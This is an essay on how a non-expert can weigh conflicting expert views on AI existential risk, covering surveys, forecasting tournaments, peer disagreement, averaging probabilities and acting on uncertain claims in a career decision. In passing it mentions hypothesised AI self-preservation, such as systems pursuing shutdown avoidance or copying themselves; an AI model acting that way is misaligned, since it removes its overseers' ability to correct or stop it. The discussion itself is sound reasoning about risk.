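Goldman shows that the second expert's agreement adds no evidence even if he follows the first only 40 per cent of the time, provided that he is just as likely to follow when the first is wrong as when the first is right. His agreement adds something only if he had some chance of noticing an error, for example because he ran his own experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none.

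In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence, for example, by choosing carefully whom to follow. If a good judge of character has picked one expert out of twenty, that choice is a reason to trust the expert, even if the judge then repeats everything the expert says.

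The 2,778 answers in the AI Impacts survey are much weaker evidence than 2,778 independent investigations would be, because many of the researchers have probably read the same few essays or heard the same famous colleagues. When the engineer talks to experts, she should ask where they got their view and whether they have ever tried to prove it wrong.

### Credentials

Recognition from other experts doesn't separate the sides well either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is close to zero. The prize is stronger evidence that they understand how to build these systems than that they can predict how the systems will affect the world.

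Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about how well they knew safety research. They were about 10 per cent of the people he emailed, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

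People who knew AI safety ideas better tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

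His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew more about safety, but slightly less about machine learning, than the other respondents.

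The engineer knows from her own work that a good programmer may know little about computer security. She could similarly give more weight to machine-learning researchers when the question is what the next systems will be able to do. When the question is whether those systems would escape control, she could give more weight to people who have studied both the safety arguments and the objections to them.

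The respondents also agreed on more than one might expect from their estimates. Although 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent must have held both views.

### Interests

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows this should learn little from a company's praise for its own drug, but a lot from its criticism of it.

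No group in the debate over AI is obviously neutral. Staff at AI companies often own shares in them, which could bias them either way, since talk of dangerously powerful products may attract investors but also regulators. Safety organisations need donors who believe that the risk is large, and many of their staff have given up other careers because of it. Sceptics have interests too. Companies that sell AI may face fewer rules if legislators think the danger is science fiction. Academics known for arguing that claims about AI are exaggerated would lose some of their reputation by changing their minds, and people who work on AI's present harms compete with safety organisations for money and attention.

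So the engineer should ask whether each person would say the same thing if it were false. If a fundraiser for a safety organisation would call the risk large whether or not it was, the statement gives her no evidence about the risk. She should give more weight to the same fundraiser saying that one of the main arguments for the risk is bad, or to a sceptic conceding that a new test result is worrying.

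Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect, and consulting more of its members will not correct it. The engineer's own interests could also bias her, since deciding that p is low would let her keep a secure salary, while deciding that it is high might let her see her work as part of saving the world.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence a novice can get, because novices can check some predictions that only an expert could make. For example, an ordinary person cannot predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right.

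Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the answer, but the people who make such forecasts also predict nearer events. Participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament estimated when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI specialist said 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts about AI, and in 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

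Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI development speeding up until superintelligence arrives within a few years. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project graded its own work, but others can check the grades because the predictions were published in advance.

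These records should make the engineer more doubtful of anyone who dismisses the danger on the grounds that AI progress is slow. They are weaker evidence about whether fast progress would be dangerous. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. If two people make the same predictions for the next three years but disagree about 2100, their short-term records can't show whose long-term forecast to trust.

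### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that it recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists, and eleven specialists who were concerned about the danger. The concerned group came from suggestions by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

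At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, so the higher estimate was still about 170 times the lower one, down from 250 times. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they heard during the project.

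Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving a chance of about 90 per cent that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups' estimates of the risk were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent, when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction.

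The groups also had different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many steps were very useful for forecasting. Concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did to large mammals on most continents.

The Institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected that answering one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants. So the engineer can't count on one test result in the next few years to settle the argument for her.

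Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude from how little participants' views had moved. One reader, a superforecaster, argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of complicated arguments about the future. Others replied that the Institute had chosen these people because they were sceptical, and that several concerned participants had forecasting records at least as good. He answered that the 2022 tournament had not selected superforecasters for scepticism, and that further discussion hadn't changed their minds either.

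He has a point, but the concerned specialists also heard the best arguments of able opponents and still put the risk at 20 per cent. If failing to persuade the other side counts against a case, it counts against both the case for AI risk and the case for dismissing it. Karger and colleagues suggest that the similar result in their tournament arose because people look for evidence to confirm what they already think, especially when nobody will check their forecasts soon.

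People may also change their minds more when they can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes what scholars said after working with their opponents in other disputes. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported that they had not, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often developed a more nuanced view of the question.

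### The people who stop listening

Few sceptics would spend 80 hours on a case they find weak. Philip Trammell argues that this can make a claim look better supported than it is, in an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for a surprising claim in five rounds. Each round convinces 60 per cent of its listeners, whether or not the claim is true, and the rest leave before the next round.

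| Round | People who hear it | People who leave | People who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 144 | 216 |
| 4 | 216 | 86 | 130 |
| 5 | 130 | 52 | 78 |

The 78 people who heard the whole case and stayed to the end all believe it. They can truthfully say that they have studied the arguments more thoroughly than almost all their critics, and that most people who heard any particular step accepted it. Of the 360 people who heard the third round, for example, 216 accepted it and 144 rejected it. Each sceptic therefore seems to have made a mistake that most informed people can see, even though 922 of the original 1,000 people rejected the case at some step.

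The agreement among the 78 is not evidence for the claim, because those who remained would all agree even if it were false. But the number who remain can be evidence. If each round convinced 70 per cent of listeners when the claim was true and 60 per cent when it was false, about 168 people would remain in the first case and 78 in the second. So the engineer should ask what share of the people who began to look into AI risk ended up convinced, and why the others stopped. That is harder to find out, because people who lose interest in a subject seldom write about it.

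The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes in the comments, adds that a movement with a bad argument or a rude leader near the start may face fewer objections later, because the people most likely to object have already left. Advance-fee fraudsters may benefit similarly from telling an implausible story, since anyone who still replies is more likely to pay.

Trammell's model leaves out how good the sceptics' objections are when they leave. Raemon, another commenter, says he became more confident in the case for AI risk over four years, partly by reading critics who did not seem to understand or address its main points. Years of poor objections are some evidence that no decisive one exists. Noosphere89 agrees that poor objections are evidence, but thinks the filter is so strong that arguments can provide only a little evidence. Raemon also stayed, and the filter selects people who find the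 objections weak. He has since seen critics address most of the real points. None has persuaded him that the risk is small, but he thinks some of their arguments might change the best response to it.

The engineer can judge a critic's reply without deciding who is right. She could ask a believer whether the critic has described the argument fairly, and ask the critic whether the believer's answer describes the objection fairly. A critic who passes this test and still rejects the argument deserves more weight than one who attacks a version of it nobody holds.

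### Disagreement between equals

The engineer puts p at 0.3, while her colleague, who has read the same books, puts it at 0.03. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers.

Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that when two equally reliable people disagree, each should move towards the other's view. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident in their own answer, because before they compared answers neither had any reason to think the other was more likely to make a mistake. If the engineer gave her colleague's figure the same weight as her own, her p would fall to 0.165.

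Thomas Kelly thinks a person may sometimes keep their original view. Suppose the evidence supports 0.03, and the colleague has weighed it properly while the engineer has not. If both move to 0.165, the colleague has abandoned a correct judgement because the engineer made a mistake. Kelly argues that the original evidence still counts after they discover the disagreement, so the person who judged it better has less reason to move. But both will think they judged it better, so someone who follows Kelly's advice needs a way to tell who did.

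The friends can check the bill with a calculator, while the engineer and her colleague can at least compare their estimates for each of Carlsmith's six premises and see where they differ. If he gave one premise a low figure because he had missed a test result she knew about, they were not equally informed, and she has a reason to move less toward his estimate. If she can find no such reason apart from his disagreeing with her, she should move most of the way to the middle between their estimates.

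Elga adds that people rarely count their opponents as peers on large and messy questions, because they also disagree about many connected questions. This fits the Institute's two groups, since a sceptic who thinks multi-step arguments are useless for forecasting won't regard someone who relies on them as an equally good forecaster.

### Reporting two figures

Moving towards other people's views can cause a problem for the next person who asks. A person's own impression is what they would believe from the arguments alone, and their all-things-considered view is what they believe after also allowing for what others think. To defer is to adopt a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. Someone who defers may have an all-things-considered view far from their own impression.

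Suppose the leader of a group of eleven people thinks some danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and the other ten, thinking for themselves, would each say 2 per cent. They respect the leader, so each moves halfway and says 11 per cent. A newcomer who asks all eleven gets an average of about 11.8 per cent, although the average of their own impressions is 3.6 per cent. The difference arises because the leader's opinion counts once in the leader's own answer and again in each of the other ten. If the newcomer adopts 11.8 per cent and repeats it, the next person to ask will count the leader's opinion yet again.

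People can avoid this by giving both figures. A member of the group might say, "My own impression is 2 per cent, but I act on 11 because I trust her judgement." The engineer should ask her experts for both. She can use their own impressions to work out what they think collectively, and then form her all-things-considered view.

The engineer should also ask how a community came to its view. Trammell's *Ingroup deference* proposes deferring to a community's unusual belief if its members started with ordinary views and changed them because of something they learned. If their views were unusual from the beginning, he recommends moving back towards what outsiders think. So a safety researcher who began as a sceptic and changed his mind after running experiments gives her more reason to move towards his view than one who has expected machines to take over since childhood. One commenter objected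 that people who are naturally open to science-fiction possibilities have been right about several of them. Trammell replied that outsiders can see that record too, so the community needs some further reason to think its view deserves more weight than outsiders give it.

The same commenter doubts that anyone should act on an all-things-considered probability. He imagines a plan that he thinks has a 90 per cent chance of making $1,000, while experts think it has a 10 per cent chance of making $100. If he averages the probabilities and the payoffs separately, he gets a 50 per cent chance of $550, which is worth $275. If he instead averages his own valuation of $900 with the experts' valuation of $10, he gets $455.

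The second calculation is better, and it shows that he should keep each person's probability paired with its payoff, not that he should ignore the experts. The engineer needs to do this too, because an expert who is more confident that extra workers would help may also think each one would help more.

### Three advisers and two averages

The engineer asks three people for their credence in the combined claim. A forecaster puts p at 0.4 per cent, a university AI researcher at 5 per cent and a safety researcher at 25 per cent. She has no reason to trust one more than another, so she wants to give them equal weight.

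The plain average is (0.4 + 5 + 25) ÷ 3, or about 10 per cent.

She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 25 per cent means one chance for and three against, or odds of 1 to 3. The other two advisers' odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 249. She multiplies 3 × 19 × 249 to get 14,193, and takes the cube root because there are three advisers. The combined odds are therefore about 1 to 24, or a probability of 4 per cent.

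The plain average is right if she thinks that one of the advisers has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be the one. Her own probability is then a third of 0.4 per cent, plus a third of 5, plus a third of 25, which is about 10 per cent. But the result depends mostly on the highest figure. If the forecaster had said 0.004 per cent, a hundred times less, the plain average would still be about 10 per cent.

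The geometric mean reflects such differences, and would fall to about 0.9 per cent. It also gives the same result whether the engineer combines the advisers' views before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all three advisers think a new test result is three times as likely if the combined claim is true as if it is false, so each triples their odds. The geometric mean is then 11 per cent in either order. With the plain average, she would get 25 per cent if she combined their views first and 22 per cent if she waited, although she had the same information in both cases. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very overconfident sceptic can lower it a long way, and an adviser who said zero would make it zero whatever the others thought.

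She has some reason to prefer the plain average, because the two groups in the Institute's collaboration seemed to hold different views of how the world works, and she may think one view is right. The geometric mean suits her better if she thinks her advisers share a view and have each judged the same evidence with some error. She should keep both estimates, 4 and 10 per cent, for now, since the difference could affect which job she chooses.

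Neither method corrects for advisers who have influenced one another. Suppose the university researcher tells her that his own impression was 1 per cent, and that he raised his estimate to 5 per cent after talking to the safety researcher. If she uses the 1 per cent figure instead, the plain average falls to about 9 per cent and the geometric mean to 2.3 per cent.

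## Acting on a claim one does not fully believe

The engineer's three advisers left her with two estimates of p, 4 and 10 per cent. If she settles on 10, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI poses no serious risk or that more people working on it would not help. She may wonder whether it is reasonable to change careers over a claim she thinks is probably false.

### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubted that the ship was seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He told himself that it had always come home safely and that Providence would protect the families on board, until he sincerely believed it was sound. The ship sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because he had stifled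 his doubts instead of investigating them, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Clifford's rule is about belief, so it does not forbid the career change. He also thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because they get better evidence by acting and watching the results. A 10 per cent chance that the ship would sink would have been reason enough for the shipowner to pay for the overhaul, even if he did not believe it would sink.

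The shipowner talked himself into a belief that saved him money, and the engineer would make the same mistake if she stayed in her job because she had decided that AI was harmless to protect her salary. Clifford's other example applies to people who leave. Campaigners on an island publicly accused members of a religious group of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. A commission found the accused innocent, on evidence the campaigners could easily have found if they had looked. An engineer who joined a safety organisation and accused an AI company's staff of recklessness, without finding out what they do, would be acting like the campaigners.

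Clifford says that someone too busy to study a question should also "have no time to believe". The engineer can't check the whole case for AI risk, so by Clifford's standard she may act on her 10 per cent estimate but may not treat it as a firm belief.

### James's three conditions

William James's *The Will to Believe* (1896) responds to Clifford's rule that no one should believe anything without sufficient evidence. Someone who follows this rule avoids some errors but also misses some truths, and James compares Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them a single wound. James thinks people may let their feelings decide what to believe, but only when evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is living, forced and momentous.

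James calls a choice living if both possibilities seem real to the person, which he measures by the person's willingness to act. The engineer would seriously consider either leaving or staying, so her choice is living. Someone who can't take superintelligence seriously does not have a living choice.

A choice is forced if there is no third possibility. James's example of an avoidable choice is going out with an umbrella or without one, because a person can stay at home. The engineer can avoid choosing between a full-time safety job and no safety work if her employer lets her work four days a week, or if the safety organisation will be hiring again next year. Her choice is forced if the post is full-time and the organisation won't offer it again. According to *The Will to Believe*, Princeton University's course notes on James, a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always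 forced, since declining amounts to not doing it. Waiting can also become a refusal. James imagines a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is certain she will prove an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

James calls a choice momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stake is large and the decision is hard to reverse. His example is an invitation to join Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. If any of these features is missing, he calls the choice trivial, as when a chemist spends a year testing a hypothesis. If the results are inconclusive, the chemist has lost time but suffered no serious harm. A software engineer who can return to her old work after a year is in a position closer to the chemist's, even if the fate of the world is at stake. A surgeon whose skills would fade while she was away might be closer to the explorer.

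So James does not permit the engineer to believe more than the evidence supports, unless her circumstances are unusual. But he sees nothing wrong with the chemist spending a year testing a hypothesis, which only requires the chemist to think it worth testing.

James also describes cases in which believing something helps make it true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone joins him. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. Part of the combined claim may work like this. If a project needs ten engineers and is useless with nine, each has a reason to join only if she expects the others to. Their confidence in one another might make the project succeed, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. They could also manage without faith if each promised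 to join once nine others had made the same promise.

### Using a premise without believing it

James thinks belief is measured by action, so forbidding someone to believe a claim also forbids them to act on it. Later philosophers separated believing a claim from acting on it. L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise in a given situation, even if it doesn't feel true. He argued that people choose what to accept but not what to believe. William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, builds on this distinction. His example is the captain of an American football team's defence, who thinks the other side will probably send a runner through the middle. He isn't sure, but he has to put his players somewhere, so he accepts that this is the play and arranges them to stop it.

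Michael Bratman argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor pretence. The engineer already accepts claims this way at work. She writes the code that displays allergies on the assumption that the network will fail while the list is loading, because a doctor might otherwise see an incomplete list. If offered a bet, she would still bet against the network failing that afternoon.

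A person can reasonably act on a claim she thinks is only 10 per cent likely to be true. A family that hears there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood tonight may go to a hotel, even though they think the house probably won't flood, because a night in a hotel is a minor inconvenience compared with drowning. The same 10 per cent might not justify selling the house. The engineer can likewise ask whether 10 per cent is enough to justify this particular career change without first deciding what to believe. Ten per cent is also far larger than the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager, the argument for betting on God because the reward would be infinite, so hard to assess.

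Alston would not call this acceptance, because he takes accepting a claim to mean regarding it as true. He thinks the captain could not accept that the other side will make a play the captain finds very unlikely, but could adopt a claim as a working hypothesis without taking a stand on its truth. By Alston's standard, the engineer would have a working hypothesis. In Cohen's and Bratman's broader sense, she can accept the combined claim when she chooses projects and set it aside when she decides how much to save for her pension.

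### When the work lasts for years

The householder can arrange insurance in an hour a year and then forget about fires. A safety job might take 1,700 hours a year, during which the engineer would plan around the combined claim, discuss it with colleagues who believe it, and perhaps defend it in public. It is less clear that she could do all this sincerely without believing the claim.

Alston thinks people can act on a claim they do not fully believe. He argues that many committed Christians accept their religion's doctrines without feeling sure of them, and that they can pray and serve others as faithfully as believers do, though with less comfort and more nagging doubts. One philosopher he quotes calls his own faith a hope and tries to act in light of it. Alston admits he has no statistics, and philosophers who write about their faith may be better than most people at separating accepting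 a doctrine from feeling sure of it.

He also says that acceptance can turn into belief as a person becomes more involved. Pascal recommended this to people who could not believe in God. As James retells it, they should take holy water and have masses said, and belief would come. In an experiment that the psychologist Leon Festinger and a colleague published in 1959, students did a dull task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did, perhaps because $1 was too little to explain why they had lied. Replications of such experiments have had mixed results.

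If this happened to the engineer, she would become a worse judge of whether to stay in the field. Clifford argues that nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate the question as fairly as someone in real doubt. She can guard against this by writing down her credence and her reasons before she starts. Suppose her credence rises from 10 to 60 per cent over two years. Her odds have then gone from 1:9 to 3:2, so she should be able to name new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 13.5. If she can't, something about her new job other than evidence has probably changed her mind.

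### Whether high stakes make knowledge harder

Some philosophers think that how bad it would be to be wrong affects what a person knows. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Jason Stanley defends a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend another in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009).

In one of Stanley's cases, Hannah wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday afternoon, but the queue at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on when she pays in the cheque, it seems right to say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. But suppose a large bill is due and her account is nearly empty, so the money must be there by Monday. Banks sometimes change their hours, and now it seems she doesn't know. Her memory is equally good in both cases, and only the consequences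 of a mistake differ. Fantl and McGrath explain such cases by arguing that if a person knows something, she can rely on it in deciding what to do. So if the risk of error is too great for her to rely on it, she doesn't know it.

The main objection is that a bill doesn't seem like something that could destroy knowledge. If it could, a friend's offer to pay the bill would restore Hannah's knowledge of the bank's hours without teaching her anything about the bank. Critics say that the bill doesn't change what Hannah knows, but that high stakes give her a reason to check the hours before relying on them. Kevin Lynch, in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, makes a similar suggestion about a psychological theory that people demand more evidence when errors are more serious. He thinks the theory probably describes what people accept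 rather than what they believe.

Nobody would say that the engineer knows the combined claim when she gives it a probability of 10 per cent, whatever the stakes. The dispute matters more for other claims in her plan. She may think she knows that the records company would take her back, because it rehired someone last year. If her family's mortgage depends on that, Stanley would say that she doesn't know yet, and his critics might say that she knows but should check. Either way, she should ask the company. Similarly, her colleague who puts p at 3 per cent may dismiss the danger over lunch, but he would need better evidence to decide whether a government should prepare for it.

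### Committing before the evidence is in

Lara Buchak's *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012) defines faith in a way that covers both religion and ordinary life. A person has faith in a claim if she acts on it, if the act is a risk (better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false), and if she would rather commit to the act than look at more evidence first. In Buchak's example, Ann and Erin are both 90 per cent sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him hers right away, while Erin asks a third person about him first, so only Ann acts on faith even though they are equally confident.

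Buchak sets two conditions for such a commitment to be rational under the usual theory of expected value. The person must be confident enough in the claim for the act to be worth doing on present evidence, and must expect to lose more by waiting than she would gain by learning more. Commitment is easier to justify if new evidence against the claim would be inconclusive, since the person might then give up an act that would have turned out well. Buchak relies on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if some possible result would lead to a better choice.

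She illustrates the account with an act worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and an alternative worth 1 either way. If changing career were like the act and staying like the alternative, they would be equally good when 10 × p = 1, which gives the engineer's 10 per cent. A credence well below one half can therefore be high enough to act on. At 4 per cent, the engineer should stay unless she learns something new.

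Suppose a study is due in six months. It has an 80 per cent chance of being encouraging if the combined claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Waiting for it will reduce the good she could do in the new career from 10 units to 9. In 1,000 cases like hers, the claim is true in 100 and false in 900, so the study is encouraging in 80 of the true cases and 180 of the false ones. If she changes career only after an encouraging result, she does 9 units of good in each of those 80 cases and none in the 180. She stays in the other 740 and does 1 unit in each. The total is 1,460 units, or 1.46 per case, compared with 1 if she decides now.

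| Her credence | Expected value if she decides now | Expected value if she waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.46 | Wait |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | Commit |

If her credence is 50 per cent, a discouraging result would lower it only to 20 per cent, and changing career would still be better than staying. The study couldn't alter her choice, so she would lose by waiting for it. If her credence is 10 per cent, she should wait unless the delay would destroy more than about two-thirds of the good she could do, which might happen if a post were closing permanently or transformative AI were very near. Few studies of AI risk would be this informative, though, and a weaker one would give her less reason to wait.

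Buchak thinks people may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and can then rationally refuse even free evidence because it might mislead them. But refusing it is rational only with a high credence in the claim, which the engineer does not have. Buchak stresses in a letter to a critic, printed in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), that faith is not rational without a sufficiently high credence and that people shouldn't manufacture one.

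Buchak's account may suit the engineer better once she has started the new work. *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (Buchak, 2017) argues that faith helps people carry through long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon when they meet counter-evidence. A researcher who reconsidered her career after every failed experiment would finish very little. The engineer could commit to a project for a fixed period and reconsider her career only when that period ends.

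### Choices that change the chooser

These calculations assume that the engineer can say how much she values each outcome. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices people can't. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. That person can't know what the life is like before living it, so she can't assign it a value. Her friends who have become vampires say they love it, but the change altered their tastes and may alter hers, so her present preferences may be a poor guide to how she will judge it. Paul thinks that having a child can present the same two problems. She suggests that a person facing such a choice can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

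After five years of safety work among people who think about future generations, the engineer might care less about hospital records. If she stayed in her current job, she might grow more attached to her patients. In either case she could look back and approve of her choice.

One reply is that how the new life would feel matters less here than in the vampire case. She is considering the move mainly to prevent a catastrophe, and she can care about that without knowing whether she would enjoy the work. She can also ask people who tried the work and left, since their tastes may be closer to hers.

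That doesn't settle which of her values should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of what a person's different selves would value. Suppose the engineer now rates staying at 6 out of 10 and leaving at 4. If she stayed, she would later rate staying at 7, and if she left, she would later rate leaving at 8. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, staying scores 6.5 and leaving scores 6. If her later self gets three-quarters of the weight, leaving scores 7 and staying scores 6.75. Philosophers have not agreed on the right weights, or on whether two selves' ratings share a common scale. She can at least ask how the change would come about. She might welcome coming to care more about future people because of something she learned, but not because her new friends would disapprove if she didn't.

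### What she can honestly say

Buchak rejects the idea that having faith means acting as if one were more certain than one is. Answering a question is an act too, so a person who acted that way would have to lie when someone asked how confident she was. The engineer can plan her work around the combined claim, but when people ask what she believes, she should tell them her actual credence.

In a job interview she could say, "I think there's about a one in ten chance that the risk is serious and that more people would reduce it, and that's enough for me to want to work on it." She isn't obliged to mention the figure if she is applying for an accounting job. If she claimed to be certain, she might have to keep up the claim for years, and her colleagues might treat her certainty as independent evidence for their own views.

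Her family would share the cost of the change, so they need to know more than an employer does. She should tell them how much income they would lose and for how long, and that she puts the chance that the claim behind the move is false at nine in ten. She should say "I can go back" only if the records company has agreed to take her back. Otherwise she should say "I think I could go back."

In public she has to say which claim her number refers to. If she still puts the chance that more people would help, given that the danger is real, at 60 per cent, then her 10 per cent for both claims together implies about 17 per cent for the danger itself. She should give the 17 per cent figure to an audience that asks how likely the danger is. She should give both figures to someone thinking of following her into the field, and explain that she got the 10 per cent by averaging three advisers' opinions.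 She can present her organisation's position as its own, with words such as "we recommend", but she shouldn't say that AI will cause a catastrophe when she thinks it probably won't. If the organisation wouldn't let her give her own figure to journalists who asked for it, she should look for a job there that doesn't involve speaking to them.

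## Comparing the options when the probabilities are in doubt

Whether a credence of 10 per cent justifies a career change depends on how much good the engineer would do in each job. To compare the jobs, she has to measure that good on one scale. The payoffs below are invented, and she would need to replace them with her own estimates.

Count the good she would do in ten more years at the records company as 1. If she leaves, she has a 30 per cent chance of getting a useful safety post, where her work would be worth 20 if the combined claim is true and nothing if it is false. If she gets no post, she returns to the records company after a lost year and does nine years' work instead of ten, worth 0.9. The expected value of changing career is therefore:

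0.3 × 20 × p + 0.7 × 0.9 = 6p + 0.63

Staying is worth 1 whatever p is. The options are equally good when 6p = 0.37, so her break-even probability is about 6 per cent. (Buchak's illustration gave 10 per cent because it assumed a smaller payoff and a post she was sure to get.)

If she takes the plain average of her advisers' figures, 10 per cent, changing is worth 1.23 and she should go. If she takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 4 per cent, changing is worth 0.87 and she should stay. So her decision depends on how she averages three people's opinions, which is uncomfortable. But she only needs to know whether p is above or below 6 per cent, so an argument about whether it is 10 or 25 per cent can't affect her choice.

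The threshold depends on her chance of getting a post.

| Chance of a useful post | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

If p is 4 per cent, she should stay even with a guaranteed post. If p is 10 per cent, she should change careers if her chance of getting a post is at least about 9 per cent. She can learn a good deal about that chance by applying.

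The threshold also depends on the other payoffs. If the safety post were worth 10 instead of 20, the threshold would double to about 12 per cent. If her records work did only half as much good as she thinks, the threshold would halve to about 3 per cent, and she should change careers whichever average she used.

### Choosing without a single probability

Both averages turn three opinions into one number. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives a reason to doubt that people always can, or should, reduce their uncertainty like this.

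Daniel Ellsberg imagined two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 by drawing a named colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn whose contents they know. No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the other urn. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they seem to think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms rule out such choices, made them himself when Ellsberg tested him, and wanted to stick to them.

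Ellsberg's explanation is that people care about how good their information is as well as which outcome it favours. He called information ambiguous if it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and thought ambiguity was likely wherever people's expectations differ widely. The engineer's advisers do differ widely, with the highest estimate more than 60 times the lowest.

She could therefore keep the whole range from 0.4 to 25 per cent, but neither option is better throughout it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing an option "objectively rational" only if that option is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither option meets that standard, so she needs another rule.

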